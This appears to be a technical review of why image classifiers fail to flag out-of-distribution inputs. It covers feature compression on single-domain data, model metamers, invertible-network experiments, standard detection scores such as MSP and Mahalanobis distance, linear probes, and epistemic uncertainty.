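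Even if every assumption held, the theorem would not show that the network ignores a property that is new at test time. The theorem describes the features only on the training distribution, where a property that never varies has zero mutual information with anything. In the earlier example, the colour input is always zero during training, so it shares no information with the features even if its weight is large, and a green image could still strongly affect them. For the network to ignore the new colour, something like weight decay must also have shrunk the weight.

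### What partial loss implies

If the loss is only partial, the question becomes how much information a detector needs. Fano's inequality gives a limit. Suppose in-domain and out-of-domain inputs are equally common, and the features carry I bits about which kind an input is. Any detector that uses only those features must have an error rate e that satisfies

h(e) ≥ 1 − I, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

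If the features carry 0.1 bit, h(e) must be at least 0.9, so even the best possible detector would have an error rate of at least 31.6%.

| Information about the domain | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.1 bit | 32% |
| 0.5 bit | 11% |
| 0.9 bit | 1.3% |

Losing most of the information is thus almost as harmful as losing all of it. But a high error rate doesn't prove that the features contain little information about the domain, because the detector may instead make poor use of what they contain. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their experiments don't measure the mutual information directly.

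The inequality means that a detector's low error rate is evidence that the features carry information about the shift. If the error rate is 11%, they must carry at least half a bit.

### Results on single-domain datasets

To test the prediction, Yang, Kar and colleagues assembled 11 datasets, each from a single visual domain, such as colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, food, rocks, playing cards or yoga poses. For each dataset, they trained networks on about two-thirds of the classes and tested them on two kinds of OOD input. In-domain inputs came from the remaining classes, such as a type of colon tissue missing from training. Out-of-domain inputs came from eight unrelated collections, including handwritten digits, street numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

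The table gives the average FPR@95 over ten of the datasets, leaving out the rocks, which the researchers treated as an outlier. FPR@95 here is probably the share of valid inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, the reverse of the usual definition, because the follow-up paper uses the same evaluation software and defines it that way. Lower is still better, and a score no better than chance would get about 95%.

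| Network | Score | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Distance to nearest training examples | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Distance to nearest training examples | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | Distance to nearest training examples | 79.7% | 0.9% |

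The two DINOv2 rows are the best evidence that training on a single domain makes out-of-domain inputs harder to detect. DINOv2 is a network trained without labels on a broad collection of images. Before fine-tuning, its features separated out-of-domain inputs almost perfectly, and Yang, Kar and colleagues use them to filter inputs before they reach the classifier. After fine-tuning on one domain, the same score on the same architecture produced many more errors. Fine-tuning improved detection of unseen classes from the same domain, though performance on them was still poor.

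The ResNet-50 was also pretrained on ImageNet before fine-tuning. With MSP, its FPR@95 was 38.9% on out-of-domain inputs and 61.8% on in-domain ones (lower is better). The paper cites these numbers as evidence that fine-tuning a pretrained network doesn't prevent collapse, but they fit a partial loss of information better than a total one. If the features carried no information that separated a colon slide from a street number, FPR@95 would be close to 95%.

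The Mahalanobis result is stronger evidence because it comes from the same network. An FPR@95 of 16.2% means that the detector misclassifies 5% of one group and 16.2% of the other, or 10.6% overall if the groups are equally large. By Fano's inequality, the features must then carry at least half a bit of information about the domain on average. Much of MSP's failure therefore comes from not using information that the features still contain. Some of that information may be left over from pretraining, since a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with a different objective had an FPR@95 of 34.7% with the Mahalanobis score.

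The paper's summary also reports an FPR@95 of 53% for a medical-image model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but in the detailed results 53.0% is the colon model's average over all eight out-of-domain collections with MSP. The figure for MNIST alone was 38.2%, which is still surprisingly high for images that look nothing like tissue. Across the eight collections, the rate ranged from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for textures. With the Mahalanobis distance instead of MSP, the average was 12.5%.

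The pattern we would expect from the theorem does appear on a few datasets. The satellite-image network had an MSP figure of 49.8% on out-of-domain inputs and 41.3% on unseen types of land use, so it confused familiar images with unrelated ones more often than with new classes from the same domain.

### Neural collapse and the loss of directions

Neural collapse, a pattern that Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, partly explains what shape the features take as information disappears. *MahaVar* (2026) explains that when training continues long after a network has fitted its training examples, the features of each class gather ever more tightly around their average. The class averages also move as far apart as possible, at equal distances from one another. Classifying an input then amounts to finding the nearest class average.

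Two points lie on a line and three lie on a flat surface, so the averages of C classes need at most C − 1 dimensions. A network with six classes and 2,048 features could use only five directions. Every image of a class would then have the same features, much as in the theorem's ideal case. Full collapse is a limit, but networks tend towards it well before they reach it.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* measures the extent of this on single-domain data using the effective rank, which counts the directions in which features vary and gives more weight to those with more variation. Four directions with equal variation have an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variation and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

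The next table combines these measurements for ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, with the out-of-domain FPR@95 from the 2025 benchmark.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Share of variation within classes | FPR@95, MSP | FPR@95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 53.0% | 12.5% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 76.6% | 3.8% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 49.8% | 13.7% |
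| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 63.7% | 52.1% |
| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 42.0% | 13.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 71.8% | 44.2% |

For the first four datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes. The garbage and rock photographs vary much more within each class, and their features keep many more directions. This supports the paper's claim that training compresses features most when the images in a class look alike.

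The link from compression to detection is less clear. The rock network kept the most directions but did badly with both scores, and the kidney network kept very few but did best with the Mahalanobis distance. The datasets also differ in other ways. For instance, the rock network was trained on only 1,245 images and classified about two-thirds of its test images correctly. Comparisons within one dataset are more informative. When the researchers fine-tuned DINOv2 on one domain, the effective rank fell during training and FPR@95 tended to rise. A training method designed to restore some of the lost directions also improved detection on average.

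The paper explains the failure mathematically. If valid and out-of-distribution features look alike within the main class directions and vary little outside them, then maximum softmax probability and ordinary distance scores must have similar distributions for the two groups. The paper presents this result as a diagnostic tool because the conditions may not hold for a particular input.

Their own measurements suggest that the second condition holds only approximately. In 28 of 30 tests on the six most compressed datasets, OOD features had more energy outside the main directions than valid features did. Collapse had left a weak signal there.

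This may be why studies disagree about whether neural collapse helps or harms detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that forcing each class into a tighter cluster made OOD detection worse. But *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared two layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The average detection error was 69.5% in the more collapsed layer and 90.6% in the less collapsed one, though the less collapsed layer was better for learning new tasks.

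Both results make sense if the effect depends on where the features of new inputs fall. When the features of valid inputs occupy very few directions, an input whose features fall outside them is easy to spot. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a detector called NeCo that relies on this. But when the network suppresses the other directions for all inputs, new inputs end up among the valid ones and are harder to spot.

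### Why varied datasets hide the problem

ImageNet contains fish, musical instruments, buildings and plates of food. The colours, textures and settings that distinguish these domains also help to distinguish the classes, so training tends to preserve them in the classifier's features. An unfamiliar image is therefore likely to differ from the training data in some way that the features record.

Varied and single-domain data differ only in degree, because domains can be nested. Yang, Kar and colleagues give the example of cats within mammals within animals. A wider domain has fewer properties that all its members share.

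Standard detection benchmarks mostly use varied collections such as ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the valid data. A detection method can do well on these benchmarks because the network has kept domain information to classify those images, but do much worse on a network trained only on tissue slides.

However, variety in the training data doesn't protect every score. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a CIFAR-100-trained network on MNIST digits. Scoring inputs by their distance to the nearest training examples gave an FPR@95 of 31.3%, compared with 2.8% for MSP. Scoring the minor directions of the features separately and combining the result with a score for the main directions reduced the distance method's FPR@95 to 2.3%. The features had kept the difference between digits and photographs, but the larger variation between classes had obscured it.

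## How can such inputs be found before a classifier is used?

An ordinary test set reveals little about what a classifier ignores, because its images vary in the same ways as the training images. If every training slide has the same stain, every test slide has it too. To find inputs that would wrongly look valid, engineers have to go beyond that test set. For example, they can construct inputs that the network treats alike and check whether a person would too.

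### How model metamers are made

The idea comes from research on human perception, where metamers are mixtures of light that contain different wavelengths but look like the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the equivalent in neural networks.

They start with a natural image or sound and record the activations it produces at one stage of a network. They then give the network white noise and measure the mismatch between the two sets of activations,

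‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A comes from the natural input and A′ from the noise. Gradient descent finds the small change to each pixel or sound sample that reduces the mismatch fastest. Engineers train networks by the same method, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Repeating the step many times turns the noise into a metamer.

Suppose an input has only two pixels and the stage computes their average. The natural input's pixels are both 0.6, and the noise's are 0.1 and 0.5, so the averages are 0.6 and 0.3. Both pixels affect the average equally, so gradient descent raises the two noise pixels by the same amount and stops at 0.4 and 0.8. The averages now match, but the gap of 0.4 between the pixels, which came from the noise, remains. In a real metamer, too, gradient descent gets no signal to correct differences that don't affect the network's response.

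A metamer's activations match those of the natural input only approximately, and two unrelated images can also produce somewhat similar activations. Feather and colleagues therefore compared each metamer's match with the matches between random pairs of training examples. They kept a metamer only if its match was far closer than those of the random pairs on three separate measures and the network gave it the same class as the natural input.

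In a feedforward network, each stage receives only the output of earlier stages, so if two inputs produce the same activations at one stage, they also produce the same activations at every later stage. Some networks have shortcut connections that would let a difference bypass the matched stage, so the researchers matched activations only where all the branches meet. Activations before that point generally still differ, which helps to locate where a network starts processing the two inputs identically.

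*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to count the directions of change that a stage ignores. If a stage takes in d numbers and responds to r independent directions of change, there are d − r independent directions in which a small change has almost no effect. In the two-pixel example this is 2 − 1 = 1, the direction that raises one pixel and lowers the other equally. Xu and colleagues made metamers for networks that analyse graphs (sets of linked items) and found extreme invariance there as well. Changes to the architecture and training reduced it only partly.

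### When is a difference truly lost?

If a dog and a cat produce activations that differ only in the sixth decimal place, a classifier will almost certainly treat them alike. But the activations still contain the information that distinguishes the two, and a more sensitive score could in principle use it to separate them.

In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) constructed exact matches instead. They worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and exploited the software step that shrinks an image before the network receives it. Suppose this step replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. The pairs (100, 100) and (80, 120) both become 100, so stripes that alternate between 80 and 120 vanish. They designed patterns that vanished in the same way but changed the correct answer to a question about the image.

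On such a pair, any method that receives only the shrunken images has an accuracy of exactly 50%. Cakiroglu and colleagues also proved that if the two processed images differ at all, and the processing involves no randomness, some method can tell them apart perfectly. Near matches therefore aren't enough, and they are easy to produce by accident. In 72 candidate pairs that the researchers made by rounding, about 1% of the output values still differed. With exact arithmetic, they could construct matching pairs for 17 of the 20 image-processing configurations they examined, and they proved that their construction couldn't work for the other three.

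By this standard, a metamer is good evidence of what a network's later stages ignore, but it doesn't prove that the information has gone.

### What people recognise in metamers

Feather and colleagues made metamers for ten image networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw an image briefly and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair", so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could recognise metamers from the early stages, which looked much like the original images. Their accuracy fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the natural images.

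The results for sound were similar. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. For both word-recognition networks tested, late-stage metamers sounded like noise to people, but the networks still identified the words.

Training with class labels doesn't seem to be the cause, because four networks that learned without labels had the same problem. A reliance on texture over shape doesn't seem to be the cause either, since training on images with altered textures made no difference.

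Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify deliberately perturbed images correctly, helped. People recognised more of the metamers from every adversarially trained image network than from its standard counterpart, while random perturbations of the same size did not help. Many late-stage metamers were still unrecognisable, though, and people had only 16 categories to choose from, which makes recognition look better than it is. For sound, the gain was larger when the researchers perturbed a time-frequency representation modelled on the ear instead of the raw waveform.

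It isn't clear why adversarial training helps. Resistance to adversarial perturbations doesn't explain it, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the metamers of the more resistant ones weren't significantly more recognisable. In another comparison, two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant, but people recognised far more metamers from the one that smoothed its signals before discarding some of them.

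Adversarial training can also make excessive invariance worse, as Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* and Tramèr and colleagues later found. This may be consistent with the metamer results, because the two tests search different places. Metamers start from noise and can end up very far from the natural image, while Jacobsen looked for changes to the image inside the small region where the network had been trained to keep its answer.

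The benefit also depends on which layer researchers examine. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searched for images that keep one class score, such as the score for "cup", close to its original value while differing as much as possible from the original image at a chosen layer. The search used an image generator trained on natural pictures, so the results looked less like noise than ordinary metamers do. It doesn't need gradients, so it works on systems whose internal workings are mostly hidden.

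Twenty-five people then sorted the images into 12 categories. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 produced more recognisable images than the standard one, but its advantage shrank when the search maximised the difference at deeper layers, because the standard network's images became easier to recognise and its own became harder. These images preserve the target score less closely than metamers preserve activations. In one test on the adversarially trained network, the score fell by an average of 34%.

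### Failures that belong to one network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Most of the other networks failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across all the networks and stages, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised, with a correlation of at least 0.86 for both images and sounds. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than required by the task. Engineers can also use other networks to pick out suspicious metamers first, so that people have fewer to check.

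People might also have peculiar invariances, but researchers can't test for them in the same way because they can't measure all the activity in a brain. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results. Several changes to training and architecture made the models' invariances less peculiar, so a recognition system doesn't need to have so many peculiar ones.

If each network ignores different things, an input that matches a natural image in several networks at once, called an ensemble metamer, should look more natural. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by adjusting an image against each network in turn, ten steps at a time, for 40,000 steps. Other networks recognised an average of 42% of the late-stage metamers, compared with under 20% in most previous experiments. This supports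 the idea, but most of the metamers still went unrecognised, and the test used other networks rather than people. The results also depended on the architecture. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers, while groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a larger scale, with 9,000 metamers and 80 networks from 15 architecture families. Each metamer had to match a natural image for all the networks in one family. The average mismatch was 0.09 within that family and 0.41 in other families, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images. Some gap is expected because the researchers optimised each metamer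 for its own family, so the gap doesn't show that similar designs naturally ignore similar things. But the metamers carried over only partly to other families, which suggests that a network with a different design can expose some inputs that a whole family treats alike. The evidence is indirect because the researchers matched the brain responses that the networks predicted, not their class scores.

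### Changing the content while holding the scores fixed

Metamers usually look like noise, which makes them easy to dismiss. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* produced more disturbing examples, in which two different recognisable images have exactly the same class scores.

The researchers built an invertible network, which converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards to recover the image. The first few numbers are the class scores, one per class, and the classifier doesn't use the rest. To make a misleading image, they combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had the class scores of the first. On MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs, they could combine almost any image content with any set of class scores.

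An invertible network is unusual, but this one was a reasonable ImageNet classifier, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. The researchers also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152, using gradient descent to match the scores approximately, and found the same weakness.

An invertible network keeps all the information in its input until it computes the class scores, so any information the scores don't reflect was available but unused. When the researchers trained a second classifier on the numbers that the first one ignored, it was more accurate than the first. Standard training gives a network little reason to use more evidence than it needs to identify the class.

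The proposed remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, turns the second classifier into an opponent. If z_s stands for the class scores, z_n for the remaining numbers and y for the correct class, the loss for one image is

−log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n).

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. In the second, q is the probability the opponent assigns to the correct class. Training the opponent raises q, while training the network lowers it, which pushes information about the class out of z_n. For example, if q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the second term falls from −0.1 to −2.3. The researchers added another term to keep training stable.

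*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* tests the loss on digits with a misleading shortcut. In one version, each training image has an extra pixel whose position indicates the class, and the test images don't have this pixel. In the other, each digit has its own background texture during training, and the textures are shuffled for the test. All the networks made almost no errors on images that kept the shortcut. The table gives their error rates when the pixel was removed or the textures were shuffled.

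| Change in the test images | ResNet, standard loss | Invertible network, standard loss | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pixel removed | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Textures shuffled | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of about 38 percentage points compares the new method with the ResNet, so part of it comes from the change of architecture. For the same invertible network, the new loss lowered the error rate by 22 points in the first test and 14 in the second. This is a substantial gain, but the network still misclassified most of the digits with shuffled textures. The loss also concerns only information about the known classes, so it does not train the network to make its scores reflect a property that was the same in every training image.

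### Would such inputs occur in practice?

Metamers come from an optimisation process that can search anywhere among all possible inputs, so a classifier for colon slides may never receive anything like them in use. They also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the search doesn't sample a network's metamers evenly, let alone in proportion to how often similar inputs would turn up.

Feather and colleagues' results partly support this objection. Across 26 image networks, they compared how recognisable each network's late-stage metamers were with its accuracy on unusual but more realistic images, such as corrupted photographs, line drawings and silhouettes. The correlations were −0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks, and neither was statistically significant. An engineer who chose a network for its recognisable metamers would have no reason to expect better accuracy on those images.

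A search through existing photographs can find similar problems. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and another large image collection for pairs of images that CLIP, a widely used network trained to match images with captions, encodes almost identically but DINOv2 does not. Each pair had to have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction. The images in these pairs differ visibly, for example in the direction an object faces or the number of objects.

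These pairs show that different real images can have very similar features, but not how often this happens, because the search selected for such pairs. They don't prove that CLIP discards the difference between the images. A cosine similarity of 0.95 still leaves an angle of about 18 degrees between the two sets of features, which a suitable classifier might use. *un²CLIP* (2025) also reports that further training can improve CLIP's performance on a benchmark of 135 such pairs.

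Held-out tests give a better estimate of how often failures will happen. Engineers leave some natural inputs out of training, such as those from a few species, hospitals or microphones, and then count how many the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. If it gets 40 of 500 held-out images wrong with confidence above the threshold, its failure rate on that kind of image is about 8%. Su and colleagues ran such tests on unseen subtypes and found large errors without using any synthetic images.

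A held-out test covers only the kinds of novelty that someone thought to leave out of training. Metamers are better for discovering that a network ignores something unexpected, because nobody has to guess in advance what that might be. Engineers could then look for natural images with the same property as the metamers and measure how often the classifier fails on them.

### Warning signs in the features

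Another approach measures how compressed the features of the known classes are, which requires no unfamiliar inputs. Training on single-domain data tends to compress the features of each class into very few directions, and the network may then have discarded details needed for new classes. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* reports that networks generalise worse to new image classes when the features of the known classes are more compressed.

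Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, turned this pattern into a prediction. They rely on two measurements of the features of valid inputs. The effective dimension, D, counts the directions in which the features of a class vary, with more weight on the examples that matter most for separating the classes. The utility, Ψ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how efficiently the compression of each class helps to separate it from the others. Together with the effective radius R, which measures the spread of each class, they determine how many random combinations of features are needed to keep P classes separable at least half the time:

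N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

With 10 classes, D = 10, Ψ = 0.95 and R = 1, N is about 53. Halving D to 5 halves N to about 26, so compression makes the known classes easier to separate. This is partly why the problem can go unnoticed when accuracy on valid inputs is good.

Chou and colleagues tested whether the measurements predict performance on new classes. They trained many networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, froze the features, and trained a new linear classifier on each network's features to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weak and inconsistent predictor of accuracy on the new classes. Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on the new classes, and those with lower effective dimension and utility generally did worse.

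They also compared two published versions of each of 20 ImageNet networks. The newer version was always more accurate on ImageNet, but its features were not always better for other tasks. For one small network, RegNet_X_1_6GF, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 79.7% in the newer version, while effective dimension fell from 11.4 to 9.2. After a new linear classifier was trained to recognise types of aircraft, the network's accuracy on that task was 23.0%, down from 40.4% with the older version.

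For 14 of the networks, both measurements indicated that the same version was better, and Chou and colleagues tested these predictions on nine other datasets. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, though that figure appears to cover all 20 networks. The predictions were much less reliable for the three vision transformers (right in 12 of 27 comparisons) than for the other networks (80 of 99). They also don't extend to corrupted images of familiar classes, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best guide.

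These results predict weak generalisation, which differs from undetected failure. Chou and colleagues gave each network labelled examples of the new classes and a new final layer, so they measured how useful the features were for learning those classes. They did not measure how confidently the original classifier would mislabel the same images, or whether a detector would flag them. A network could have features that separate dogs from cats well and still label every dog a cat with 98% confidence, because its original final layer does not use those features to distinguish them. Another network could have features that are nearly useless for learning new classes, but have low enough confidence on unfamiliar images for a simple threshold to reject them.

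## Why do standard detectors miss these inputs?

Engineers usually build a detector's score from valid data alone, because they don't know what other inputs the classifier will receive. The score therefore measures something that tends to differ for OOD inputs, such as confidence or distance from the training examples. The detector misses any OOD input that scores like valid data.

### Four standard scores

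In the table, z_k is the logit for class k, p(k) is the softmax probability, h is the input's feature vector and μ_c is the average feature vector of class c. The covariance matrix Σ measures how widely valid features spread around their class averages in each direction.

| Score | Formula | What it measures | Sign of an OOD input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | max_k p(k) | How strongly the classifier prefers one listed class to the others | Low |
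| Energy score | log Σ_k exp(z_k) | How large the logits are overall | Low |
| Mahalanobis distance | min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | How far the features are from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread | High |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance from h to its k-th closest training example | Whether training examples had similar features | High |

The energy score uses information that softmax removes. Logits of 4 and 0 give the same MSP as logits of 8 and 4, about 98%, but their energy scores are 4.02 and 8.02. If most valid inputs score around 8, the energy score can flag the first input and MSP can't. But neither would flag the sheepskin rug from the toy cat-versus-truck network, whose logits of 10 and 0 give an energy score of 10.0, compared with 4.0 for an ordinary cat.

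The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction. Suppose valid features have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An input 2 units from the average in the first direction has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, while an input only 0.3 units away in the second has a squared distance of 0.3²/0.01 = 9. This scaling is sensible if large deviations in the first direction are harmless, but it can hide a real difference in that direction.

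The nearest-neighbour distance assumes less about the shape of the data than the Mahalanobis distance does. If the features of a class form a ring, a point at the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no training example is nearby. *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision* (2019) used the simplest version of the nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance to the closest training example.

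### Uncertainty between known classes

Softmax estimates how likely each class is, assuming the input belongs to one of them. Suppose 100 inputs look the same to a cat-versus-truck network, and 10 are cats and 90 are dogs. A well-trained classifier should still assign nearly 100% confidence to "cat", because all the valid inputs among them are cats. That confidence does not reflect the 90% chance that the input is out-of-distribution (OOD).

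Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is about which known class an input belongs to, from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the input comes from a different distribution. Their main criticism of logit-based scores is that these scores use label uncertainty as a stand-in for OOD uncertainty.

A valid input can have high label uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, such as a keyboard beside a mouse, and a good classifier may split its probability between them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and found that classifiers were much less certain about them than about other valid images. The AUROC for separating these photographs from images of unseen classes was only about 0.6.

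OOD inputs can also have low label uncertainty. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified many images in a set of striped textures with very high confidence, and logit-based scores did little better than chance at separating the set from ImageNet photographs. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD collections.

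Some of the accepted inputs in these tests may be harmless. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted 95.6% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model could have labeled many of those pairs correctly. Accepting striped textures is a clearer failure because they have no correct ImageNet class.

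### Splitting the error with a probe

A detector may fail because the features lack the information needed to separate valid from OOD inputs, or because it doesn't use information that is there. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the features of images labelled as valid or OOD, then tested it on new images from the same collections. Ordinary detectors aren't trained on labelled OOD examples as the probe is, so they treat the probe's AUROC as an estimate of the best separation any feature-based detector could achieve. They call the probe's remaining error irreducible and attribute it to indistinguishable features.

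They applied this to four ImageNet-trained networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The OOD images were textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images of objects outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Even the probe couldn't fully separate the harder collections from valid images. In a later test on ImageNet-OOD, the probe's error was still above 5% for the largest network, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data.

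Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the Mahalanobis distance's error came from irrelevant features. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most, to valid and OOD features together. Keeping only 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these directions, whichever number performed best, raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the probe.

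In an invented example, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75, using the best directions raises it to 0.87, and the probe reaches 0.90. The total error is 0.25, of which indistinguishable features account for 0.10, irrelevant features for 0.12 and other causes for 0.03. The error from indistinguishable features corresponds roughly to lost information, and the rest to unread information.

Irrelevant features make detection much worse because their ordinary variation adds up. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and OOD inputs differ from valid ones by 3 units in just one of them. A score that used only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.98. The squared distance over all 100 features averages 100 for valid inputs, with a standard deviation of about 14. The shift adds only 9 to that average, so a score based on this distance has an AUROC of about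 0.67.

Designers can't restrict a detector to the useful feature, because they don't know in advance which one that is. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD significantly worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an especially clear case of detectors failing to use information in a network's features. A linear probe on the features of a network trained on CIFAR-100 separated CIFAR-10 images from valid inputs with an AUROC of 0.953. On the same features, the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances reached only 0.635. Balachandran also proves that, when valid and OOD features form bell-shaped clouds that differ only in their centres, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on how far apart the centres are relative to the usual spread. It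 does not depend on the direction of the shift, which a probe can learn from labelled examples.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs overlapped those for cats. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. This failure is harder to classify because the overlap appeared in a plot of only the two main directions of variation, and the other directions could still contain some information that distinguishes dogs from cats.

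### Is the probe's result a real limit?

Other detectors can outperform a linear probe. Suppose a single feature is near 1 for cats, near −1 for trucks and near 0 for OOD inputs. A linear probe can only rank inputs by increasing or decreasing feature value, so its AUROC is 0.5. The distance to the nearest class average perfectly separates the OOD inputs from the cats and trucks. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances can both give nonlinear boundaries of this kind.

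In theory, the best score is how common a feature vector is among OOD inputs divided by how common it is among valid ones. A linear probe can rank inputs the same way when OOD and valid features each form a single bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for both. Valid features usually form a separate cluster for each class, so this condition rarely holds exactly.

Some evidence suggests that more flexible probes extract more information from a model's features. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that small neural networks classified corrupted images from frozen features more accurately than linear probes did. That experiment measured accuracy on known classes, so it doesn't show how much a flexible probe would improve OOD detection.

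The probe can also overstate how well unseen objects can be detected. If one collection has sharper photographs than the other, the probe may learn to recognise sharpness, which would not help with blurry photographs of the same unseen objects.

Still, the estimate seems useful in practice. When Li and colleagues tested networks of different sizes, the probe always had a higher AUROC than the best of six standard scores. Their claim that no feature-based method could remove the remaining error is too strong, but a large error from a well-trained probe is good reason to suspect that the features have lost important information.

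### Combining scores

MSP and the Mahalanobis distance make different mistakes, so Li and colleagues combined them by rescaling the two scores and adding them. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or the photographs of plants and animals. ViM, a more elaborate method that combines features and logits, was also inconsistent.

Combining scores helps when one of them uses information that the other ignores, as a distance score does for the sheepskin rug. It can't help with the toy network's dog, whose features are identical to a cat's.

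*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz et al., 2025) suggests one way useful features can have little effect on the logits. The last layer multiplies each feature by a learned weight, and training can leave that weight very small if the feature does little to separate the known classes. If a feature never exceeds 1 on valid inputs, a value of 5 is abnormal, but with a weight of 0.01 it adds only 0.05 to a logit. The COSTARR method compares features before and after this weighting, and the paper reports that its improvement in detecting unknown classes depends on using both.

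*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes a related failure in which detectors check only whether familiar features are missing, so an object with all the expected features and one strange addition can pass as normal. The paper proposes counting whatever the familiar features leave unexplained, but this also relies on the network's response to the addition.

### Measuring uncertainty about the parameters

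Training data rarely determine a network's parameters completely. Several settings may fit the data about equally well but disagree about an unfamiliar input. Bayesian methods represent this with a probability distribution over the parameters, while deep ensembles train several networks and compare their answers. The total uncertainty about the label y divides into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(prediction) + I(y; θ),

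where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and θ stands for the parameters. The last term, called epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the answer depends on which parameters are right.

Suppose one network gives a 90% probability of "cat" and another gives 10%. Their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits come from their disagreement, which is the epistemic uncertainty. If both networks had given 50%, the total would still be 1 bit, but the epistemic uncertainty would be zero. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore a better candidate for detection than MSP, since it can separate a strange input from a photograph that shows two known objects.

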